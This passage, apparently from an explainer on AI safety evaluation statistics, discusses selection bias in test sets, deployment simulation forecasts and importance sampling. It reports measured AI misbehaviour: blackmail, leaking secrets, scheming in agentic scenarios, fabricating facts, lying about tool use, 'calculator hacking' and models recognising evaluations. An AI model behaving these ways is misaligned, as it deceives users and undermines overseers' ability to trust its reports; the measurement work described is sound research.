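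Comparisons between models depend just as much on the choice of environment. In the environment where Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs, GPT-4o did so in 8%. In another, the models reviewed transcripts from copies of themselves and had to decide whether to recommend deployment despite signs of cheating. GPT-4o recommended it in 89% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in fewer than 1%. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that some of the failures in this environment may come from confusion about the task.

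Changing the scenario's date made little difference, but adding content unrelated to the misbehaviour, such as extra emails to sort, raised misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's and left Google's about the same. A tester who added emails to make the inbox more realistic would therefore have unintentionally changed the comparison between developers.

Other experiments changed a few lines of the instructions. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one of many follow-ups to *Agentic Misalignment* and tests smaller models. Adding three lines that told the model to use all available information, including personal information, raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B from 18% to 68% and that of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 28% to 61%. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, stating the probability of an audit in the instructions cut harmful behaviour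 by 18 to 49 percentage points in three leading models.

Both changes bear fairly directly on blackmail. Permission to use personal information comes close to requesting it, and the threat of an audit gives the model a reason to avoid it. The two results show that a single figure for blackmail means little without the accompanying instructions.

Variation can also uncover failures that a famous scenario misses. According to *From 8B to Frontier*, another LessWrong post, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs and enabled a death in 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic stayed at 0–1% in every condition. These low rates are reassuring about that family of scenarios but are weaker evidence about other situations, since the developers had good reason to train against such a well-known test.

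Before seeing any results, the evaluator lists the scenario details to vary, then draws combinations at random and runs each several times. With 20 versions and 20 runs each, measured failure rates would range from roughly 10% to 50% by chance even if every version had a true rate of 30%. A wider spread means that the details matter, and a published version near the top of the range suggests that somebody chose it for its result. The report should give the median, the range and the published version's position in it.

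Varying a feature that was present at selection raises a further difficulty. Ruan and colleagues varied whether the model had a long-term goal, how much pressure it was under, how specific the hints were and who was watching, and concluded that the goal was the strongest driver of scheming. But they had selected scenarios that produced scheming in runs with both a goal and a light hint. Removing the goal would probably have lowered the rate of scheming somewhat even if goals had no special influence. This is the circular analysis described earlier.

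Even a fair average over versions is not the rate of misbehaviour in real use, because the evaluator decides how often each detail appears. Järviniemi and colleagues put a conflict of goals into 75% of their runs and a threat of replacement into half, because they expected these to produce more misbehaviour. They note that there is no canonical mix to use instead. Every version is also a variation on a situation that the original tester invented.

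### Measuring distance from public chat logs

Comparing a prompt set with a public collection of real chatbot conversations takes little effort, but it gives the weakest evidence of bias. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from one such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur measured the similarity of two prompts by the distinctive words they share and, separately, by their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

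The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries on the first measure, and 0.19 and 0.055 on the second. On two further measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both benchmarks does not cover a range that includes ordinary use.

This kind of gap partly reflects how narrow the benchmark is. A set of ordinary cooking questions would also be more similar to itself than to a mixture of everything people ask. The near-duplicates that Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench also raise its similarity to itself. It is more informative to compare 0.057 with the average similarity of real queries to one another. If that average is also about 0.05, the benchmark prompts are no more remote from a typical query than another user's query would be.

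Distance from ordinary chats is also not evidence of distance from real attacks. Most people who use a chatbot are not trying to break it, so a random sample of their messages will contain few attacks. A good collection of attack prompts should lie far from that sample, and might lie close to what attackers send. Kaur makes this point and adds that no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers seldom use openly criminal wording, which is a separate reason to doubt AdvBench. The average distance from everyday chats is not evidence for or against their argument.

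A test set's distance from real traffic doesn't reveal the size or direction of the bias, because in the covariance formula distance reflects the ratio r but not f, the model's chance of failing. Suppose two sets are equally far from the traffic of the hypothetical chat service, where the true failure rate is 0.049%. A set of blatant criminal requests that the model always refuses gives a rate of 0%, which understates the true rate. A set of jailbreaks that usually work gives a rate of 60%, which overstates it by a factor of about 1,200.

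A short distance doesn't rule out selection bias either. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real conversations and would probably look much like ordinary ones on these measures, but in most categories they produced failure rates far above those in production.

The comparison is more useful for finding gaps. For each real query, the evaluator can look up the most similar prompt in the set, then read the queries that have no close match. These queries show which parts of ordinary use the failure rate leaves out. WildChat would also work for this, with the limits described earlier.

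### Choosing a check

The checks worth running depend on what the evaluator knows about the set. A set can pass them all and still give an unrepresentative failure rate, because it can be stable, fair between models and varied in its details while describing situations that almost never arise.

| What is known about the set | What to run | Result that signals selection bias | What remains unknown |
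|---|---|---|---|
| The makers kept prompts that a model failed | Each prompt ten more times on the same model | The failure rate falls well below the rate at selection | How common the remaining hard prompts are in use |
| The tested model, or a relative, helped to choose, write or grade the prompts | Several unrelated models, on this set and on an unfiltered one | The tested model does worse than the others only on this set | Whether prompts that are hard for every model are typical |
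| Rejected prompts survive, or people can write new ones to the same brief | The same models on filtered and unfiltered prompts | The filtering model fails more on the filtered ones, and unrelated models do not | Bias in the brief itself |
| The rate comes from one scenario or a few | Randomly drawn versions, each many times | The spread is wider than chance allows and the published version is near the top | How often any version occurs in use |
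| Nobody recorded where the prompts came from | A comparison with public chat logs | Whole areas of ordinary use have no similar prompt | The size and direction of the bias, and the distance from real attacks |

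## Sampling ordinary use

A developer who wants to know how often a model fails in ordinary use can draw a random sample of that use and count the failures. If every input in the target distribution P has the same chance of entering the sample, the ratio r is 1 for every kind of input, and the covariance term from the first section is zero no matter which inputs the model fails on. The developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. The estimate is still subject to sampling noise and grader error.

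Content platforms already measure rule-breaking material this way. Meta and YouTube draw random samples of views, have reviewers check what the viewer saw, and publish the share that included rule-breaking material. Meta calls this share prevalence. User reports would be easier to count, but they have the same gaps as the user complaints discussed earlier. The number of posts removed is also a poor measure, because it rises when filters improve as well as when violations become more common. Platforms count views because a video that a million people watch does more harm than one that nobody opens. A chatbot reply usually has one reader, so the nearest equivalent is the share of replies that break the rules.

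Platforms sample past activity, but a developer about to release a model has no traffic for it yet. Deployment simulation therefore uses traffic from the model that the new one will replace.

### The procedure

Williams and colleagues first draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. If the draw picks the fourth message in a conversation about a tax return, the pipeline keeps everything up to and including that message (the "prefix") and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it. The new model then writes its own reply in an environment meant to match the real product.

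The draw picks individual messages, so a conversation with twenty user messages is twenty times as likely to be sampled as a conversation with one. The resulting failure rate is per reply. If failures were independent, a rate of 50 per 100,000 replies would mean that about 0.5% of ten-reply conversations contained a failure.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but the estimates didn't meaningfully improve. The earlier replies in the prefix also come from the old model, so the new one sometimes continues a conversation that it would have taken in a different direction.

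Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The team adds anything important to its list of categories, writes grader instructions for each one, and freezes the instructions. The forecast for each category is the share of simulated replies that the grader marks as failures. Freezing the instructions stops the team from adjusting a grader until the forecast looks good.

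After release, the team runs the same graders on real replies. It checks whether the audit missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast came. Since the same grader produces both the forecast and the production rate, a grader that misses half of all failures in the simulation and half in production will not cause forecast error. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation resembles production, but both rates could still be far from the true one.

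### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three previous models. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment, and most of the rest are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

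Three launches with 20 categories each gave 60 forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it seems, because GPT-5.4's rates run from 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any forecast that puts the common failures high and the rare ones low will correlate well with the outcomes. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's production rates unchanged. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

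Williams and colleagues had anticipated this comparison and made it their main preregistered hypothesis, which means that they published the hypothesis and the scoring rule before seeing the outcomes. The score was the negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a category the rate p, and graders then find K failures in N replies, the score per reply is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The forecasts for GPT-5.4 therefore did not beat assuming that nothing would change.

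A few categories determined the result, because the penalty for the same proportional error grows with the true rate. The penalty for misestimating a failure rate of 300 per 100,000 by a factor of two is a hundred times the penalty for misestimating a rate of 3 per 100,000 by the same factor. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
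|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did much worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools, and these two differences almost cancel. It did worse overall mostly because of calculator hacking, and the two methods would have been nearly tied without that category.

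The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. That is useful because developers mostly want warning of large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

Developers see the forecast before release. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for a fall, but the rate rose.

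The false alarm on harassment was avoidable. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6, but its production rate was 56.0, so the simulation evidently underestimates harassment. Comparing the old model's simulated rate of 37.6 with the new model's 36.5 removes most of that error and correctly suggests little change. Williams and colleagues predict the direction of change this way.

Reusing an earlier model's failure rates can't forecast a rise, requires that someone has already graded that model's traffic, and gives no information about new kinds of failure. Any forecasting method should still have to beat this baseline, but coverage of the simulation method mostly left it out. OpenAI's announcement compares the simulation with the old rates only on categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and The Decoder's news article on the method, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how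 often AI models will fail*, doesn't mention the old rates.

The paper discloses this result and the corrections behind it. The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on April 20, a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made after the release but without knowledge of the outcomes. After looking, the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look worse than they were. It also corrected an error in the estimates based on Challenging Prompts, the comparison set discussed earlier. The simulation did not beat the old rates in the first version (p = 0.64), the second (p = 0.20) or the corrected one (p = 0.66).

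### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's launch and found that it would have caught this before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the evidence that the audit finds new failures comes from one fairly common example.

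For GPT-5.4, their audit of production traffic found no new kinds of misbehavior. They infer that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. This assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times in 700,000 replies. A kind occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and fewer than ten times in only about one sample in 200. The arithmetic is sound, but perfect detection is much harder to assume for subtle deception than for browser misuse.

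The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own conversations after release, which can be called a self-replay. Any forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / outcome = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / outcome).

The first factor holds the model and the replay environment fixed and varies only the conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second holds the model and the mix of conversations fixed and varies only the environment, so it measures how unfaithful the replay is. The factors can cancel, making the forecast right by accident, for example if the replay halves a rate and the change in traffic doubles it.

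The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference. If they are right, future forecasts should be better, though no published launch results show this yet.

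Before release, a developer can check part of this by replaying the old model on its own recent traffic and comparing the results with what the model actually did. A close match is only partly reassuring, because the new model may use tools in ways the old one never did.

Agents' tasks are hard to replay faithfully because they involve tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

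When the simulator invented tool results without help, a judge model that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, its misalignment rates roughly matched the real ones.

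These results apply only to tasks for which OpenAI had saved the complete state of the code. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might notice what they missed. OpenAI still lists deployment simulation among its methods in its December post *How we measure alignment* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which covers that post, reports a warning that a model may recognise even a replay of real conversations as artificial if the simulated tool results are inconsistent.

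### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies, and compared the rate for each category with the rate in production. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent ChatGPT conversations. Most categories had average errors within a factor of three.

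That is a good result for data two or three years old, and an outsider's main alternative is a set of selected prompts whose failure rates can be hundreds of times too high. But in a companion study with five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, which is a wide spread. If an outsider's replay gives 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the production rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a failure happens 5 or 20 times in 100,000.

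WildChat also gives some information about how models differ. Within each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their production rates, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. In the replay, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, although none of the models in the original conversations had done it.

The results were weakest for the six categories most connected with agents, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. The size of that figure is doubtful. They also report an average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agentic ones, so the two numbers can't both describe the same kind of error. Larger errors in the agentic categories are plausible, since WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. They are also a serious weakness,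 because those categories include GPT-5.4's four most common failures in production: fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools.

Developers generally don't release a model's private reasoning to outside researchers, although it helps a grader recognise concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll found that without the reasoning, the average error on misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference small enough to be chance, but the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. They also generated the WildChat replies with the same safeguards that ChatGPT uses. A researcher who reaches a model through a programming interface may get different safeguards, and so a different failure rate.

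All of this validation concerns OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat, which older OpenAI models helped produce, predicts the behavior of other companies' models as well. Only those companies have the production traffic needed to check.

### What the sample leaves out

The forecasts apply to the traffic that the developer sampled. Besides the exclusions listed earlier, Williams and colleagues left out employees' chats, Codex and all traffic from software that calls OpenAI's models directly. They used employees' Codex tasks only in the tool experiment. If a fifth of all conversations are missing from the sample and fail five times as often as the rest, the true failure rate is 1.8 times the sampled one, and a larger sample of the remaining conversations will not reveal the difference.

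The sample also misses attackers who arrive after release. In the worked example, 0.1% of requests push the model to do something it should refuse. Suppose somebody publishes a recipe for such requests and the share rises to 0.5%. Failures in traffic would rise from 488 to about 1,290 per million conversations without any change in the model, and a sample drawn before the recipe spread would miss almost all of the increase. A more capable model is also a more attractive target, so its release may bring in more attackers.

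The same applies to new tools. If the new model can send emails and the old one couldn't, last month's conversations contain few or no requests to send an email. The ratio r for such requests is then close to zero, and a failure like sending a private file to the wrong person is very unlikely to appear in the simulation. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method can handle such a change. Their test covered successive versions of one product, released a few months apart.

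Ordinary drift, the change in usage with the seasons and the news, is a smaller problem. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period, which gives broader coverage and some protection against seasonal effects. Because usage also varies from week to week, they now suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts.

### How many conversations a forecast needs

If a failure occurs at a rate f per conversation, a random sample of n conversations will contain none with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) when f is small. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations and a sample of 1 million, this is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Williams and colleagues use the same example to show the limits of their method.

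If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, about 90% of samples of a million conversations will contain no failures and give an estimated rate of zero. The rest will put the rate at ten times its true value or more, because even one failure in a million conversations suggests a rate of one in a million.

If failures occur in a fraction f of conversations, a sample needs about 3/f conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Estimating f to within roughly 20% takes about 100 failures, or about 100/f conversations.

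| True failure rate | Expected failures in 1 million conversations | Chance of seeing none | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Sample for an estimate within about 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically 0 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 30 million | 1 billion |

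OpenAI estimates that the lowest failure rate its own experiments can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 failures per 100,000, a developer would need about 1.6 million conversations for each model.

Somebody also has to read every flagged reply, because false alarms can far outnumber real failures. A grader that wrongly flags one sound reply in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms in a million conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be expected only 0.1 times in the same sample.

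Rare failures still matter if they are severe. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. A developer who wants to estimate such a rate before release has to sample likely failures more heavily than they occur, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

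## Oversampling likely failures with known probabilities

A tester can oversample likely failures and still estimate the true failure rate, as long as the tester sets and records each input's probability of being drawn before sampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester multiplies each result by its importance weight, P(x)/Q(x), the input's share of the target mix divided by its share of the test mix. In the worked example of the hypothetical chat service, type C requests (the ones that push the model to do something it should refuse) made up 0.1% of traffic and 60% of the test set, so each type C failure counts as 1/600 of a failure. Everyday requests made up 98% of traffic and 10% of the test set, so each everyday failure counts as 9.8 failures.

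### Why the weights work

Suppose a tester draws n inputs from Q, runs the model once on each, and writes yᵢ = 1 if the model fails on input xᵢ and 0 if it passes. The importance-sampling estimate is

F̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] yᵢ.

Each draw produces input x with probability Q(x), and the model then fails with probability f(x). The expected value of one weighted result is therefore

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = F(P).

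Q(x) cancels, so the covariance term that caused the selection bias disappears, however strongly the tester favoured prompts that fail. In the worked example, 1,000 test prompts produce on average 0.01 everyday failures, 3 on sensitive subjects and 120 of type C. After weighting, these count as 0.098, 0.19 and 0.2. They add up to 0.488 failures per 1,000 prompts, which is the true rate of 0.049%. The unweighted rate was 12.3%.

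The cancellation requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever P(x) and f(x) both are, so the tester must have some chance of drawing every input that users might send and the model might fail on. If the tester leaves out everyday requests because they look harmless, the estimate settles at 390 failures per million instead of 488. A larger sample doesn't correct the error, and the tester can't detect it from the results.

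Correct weights remove the bias but not the noise, so a test set that is good at finding faults can still give a noisy estimate of their rate. The table shows how many prompts the worked example needs for a standard error equal to 10% of the true rate.

| Sampling plan | Everyday | Sensitive | Type C | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 205,000 |
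| The fault-finding test set, reweighted | 10% | 30% | 60% | 408,000 |
| Best mix for estimating the rate | 80.7% | 15.6% | 3.7% | 62,000 |

The fault-finding set needs twice as many prompts as a plain random sample to give an equally precise estimate. A fifth of the failures in traffic come from everyday requests, and the set contains so few of these requests that the estimate depends on a few failures with a weight of 9.8 each. Even the best mix reduces the number of prompts needed by only a factor of 3.3, because the everyday failures are scattered over 98% of the traffic. Reducing it further would require knowing which everyday requests are likely to fail.

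If each prompt always failed or always passed, the ideal sampling distribution Q would contain only the failing prompts, in proportion to their share of traffic. Every draw would then fail and carry the same weight, equal to the true failure rate, so a single draw would give that rate exactly. Building this Q requires knowing every failure beforehand, so practical methods approximate it.

### Keeping some ordinary draws

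A poor approximation can do worse than plain sampling. Suppose the tester is so sure everyday requests are safe that only 0.1% of the draws go to them. Each everyday failure then has a weight of 980. A sample of 10,000 prompts contains about ten everyday requests, and in 999 samples out of 1,000 the model passes all of them, giving an estimate of around 390 failures per million. In the remaining sample, one everyday failure pushes the estimate to about 10%, some 200 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate, but any single estimate is unreliable.

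Defensive mixing, a remedy that the statistician Tim Hesterberg described in 1995, takes a fixed fraction λ of the draws from P itself:

Q̃(x) = (1 − λ) Q(x) + λ P(x).

Since Q̃(x) is at least λP(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 the largest possible weight is 10, and in the example the share of everyday requests rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Mixing also satisfies the condition on Q̃, because anything users might send now has some chance of entering the sample. The drawback is that a tenth of the prompts are ordinary and mostly uninformative. Rare everyday failures also remain hard to find. The 10,000 prompts would now include about 990 everyday requests, but the chance that the model fails on at least one of them is still only about 9%.

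### Learning where failures cluster

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to measure very low failure rates in language models. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 runs. Estimating that rate to within roughly 20% takes about 100 failures (see the previous section), so plain sampling would need about 10 million runs.

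The inputs were school maths problems built from nine templates. Each template has blanks for names, objects and numbers, and filling them in gives about 100,000 versions. Kim and colleagues defined P as the uniform distribution over those versions, so they knew the exact probability of every input. They tested three fairly small models, collecting several replies to each problem and taking the majority answer as the result.

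The failures clustered heavily. In a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred when the ratio used one cup of water, which prompted the model to make an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons. In another template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A tester who knew this in advance would draw more problems with those values. Kim and colleagues found the values with the cross-entropy method, which goes through several rounds:

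1. Draw a batch of problems, with every value of every blank equally likely in the first round.
2. Keep the problems that the model got wrong, and give each the weight P/Q for the mix it came from.
3. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of failures that had each value.
4. Move the sampling mix a tenth of the way towards those shares, and draw the next batch.

Suppose a blank has 20 possible values, and one of them accounts for 86% of failures. Its share of the draws starts at 5%, rises to about 13% after one round, and reaches about 58% after ten, the number Kim and colleagues used. The weights in the second step keep one round's oversampling from feeding into the next. Without them, the mix would shift towards the most common kind of failure and undersample the others. At the end, Kim and colleagues mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of draws from P and calculated the weighted failure rate.

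The largest gain was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where importance sampling matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs. With the largest number of votes per problem and 10% of draws from P, the median gain across the 17 reported combinations of model and template was about 4.6, and the second-highest was 17. On the template with the gain of 156, taking the majority of four replies instead of sixteen reduced the gain to 1.06. More votes remove accidental errors and leave the ones that a particular input reliably causes, which are easier to target.

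These gains are probably optimistic. Kim and colleagues report them for the best batch sizes they tried, and only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in roughly 99 of 100 repeated samples. They could check this because they had calculated the true rate separately, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't pick settings that way.

Measuring reliability at the five-nines level, or one failure in 100,000, is also still a goal. Kim and colleagues got relative standard errors of around 1% on failure rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, which are 10 to 100 times as high. The cross-entropy method changes its sampling mix only after a round that contains failures. At a rate of one in 100,000, even their largest batch, 100,000 problems, would contain only one failure on average. For combinations with no observed failures, they could give only an upper bound on the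 failure rate, of about five in a million.

For safety testing, the main limitation is that P comes from templates somebody wrote. A uniform draw over names and numbers is easy to define, but it isn't based on what people actually ask. A failure here also means that the majority vote over several replies is wrong, whereas a chatbot user usually sees a single reply. Kim and colleagues say that the method may be less effective for single replies, whose failures are more scattered, and for models whose errors don't cluster.

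### Choosing which replies to check

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) considers a tester who can easily run a model on a large pool of test items but can get correct answers for only a few. Picking the items about which the model is least certain would overestimate its error rate, since these tend to be harder than average. The overestimate is larger for overconfident models, so it could also distort comparisons between models.

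In active testing, the tester instead gives every remaining item a probability, with higher ones for likely errors, and draws the next item at random. The probabilities can change after each answer. This makes the correction more complicated than P/Q, because the tester never draws the same item twice and the mix keeps changing. Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth had worked out suitable weights in a 2021 paper on training data. If the pool has N items and the tester will check M of them, the item drawn at step m, with probability q, gets the weight

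v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If all remaining items are equally likely to be drawn, the second bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If the tester will check 100 items from a pool of 1,000, an item drawn first with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of about 0.55, and one drawn first with half the uniform probability gets about 1.9. If the tester checks the whole pool, every weight is 1 because no items are left out. Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum probability, for the same reason as in defensive mixing.

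On image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many checked items as random sampling for the simpler datasets, and about half as many for CIFAR-100, a harder one. The savings depended on guessing well where the errors were. When one network's own uncertainty guided the selection, active testing did worse than random sampling, apparently because the network was sometimes confidently wrong. Predictions from several separately trained networks worked much better.

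The same idea also helps with false alarms in large random samples. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 replies at random from ordinary use, and an automated grader flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers have time to read 1,000 replies, so they read 500 random flagged ones and 500 random unflagged ones. Each flagged reply they read represents 2 in the sample, and each unflagged one represents 198. If the reviewers confirm 250 of the flagged replies as failures and find one failure among the unflagged ones, the estimate is 500 + 198 = 698 failures per 100,000. Reading only the flagged replies would have missed the estimated 198 failures among the unflagged ones. But more than a quarter of the estimate comes from a single failure that the grader missed, so the developer should probably have reviewers read more unflagged replies before trusting it.

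The weights correct for how the tester chose items from the pool, but not for how the pool was assembled. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a uniform draw from the pool gives an unbiased estimate of the target rate only if the pool is itself a sample from the target distribution. Active testing on a pool of vivid prompts therefore gives an accurate failure rate for vivid prompts, which may differ from the rate in the target distribution.

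### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, 2025) estimates this without oversampling. It replaces each prompt's pass or fail result with its elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour, written f(x) here. A prompt that passed once may have a probability of 1% or of one in a million, and the difference is informative even if no test reply failed.

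They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above each one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima, suggests that the tails of many distributions are close to straight on such a plot. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in 10,000 or 100,000.

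For the worst prompt's elicitation probability p, −log p shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. The values of −log p are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it twice more gives 5.2 for the worst in 10,000, a probability of about 0.6%, and 3.9 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 2%.

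To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write many requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and measured the probability that each would produce a specific harmful reply. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with the results on up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off, though most of the probabilities were tiny.

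The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a forecast can change noticeably with the sample.

Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one reply in a deployment shows the behaviour. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, no single prompt is likely to cause a failure, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Their forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20. Such forecasts help in deciding whether a failure is likely at all, but are too coarse for comparing two versions of a model.

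The method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so it can extrapolate to a larger number of prompts but cannot correct for a difference between Q and P. A forecast from 1,000 vivid prompts applies to 100,000 more prompts of the same vivid kind. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may take it into new settings. They tested deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test set. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries but have not checked this.

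### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's replies instead of its prompts. It estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to one particular request, when that chance may be one in 10,000. The researchers draw replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and weight each reply by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered version's. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

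*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of failures without altering the model. The method generates many replies in stages, devotes more effort to partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any rule for allocating this effort, although a poor rule makes it noisy.

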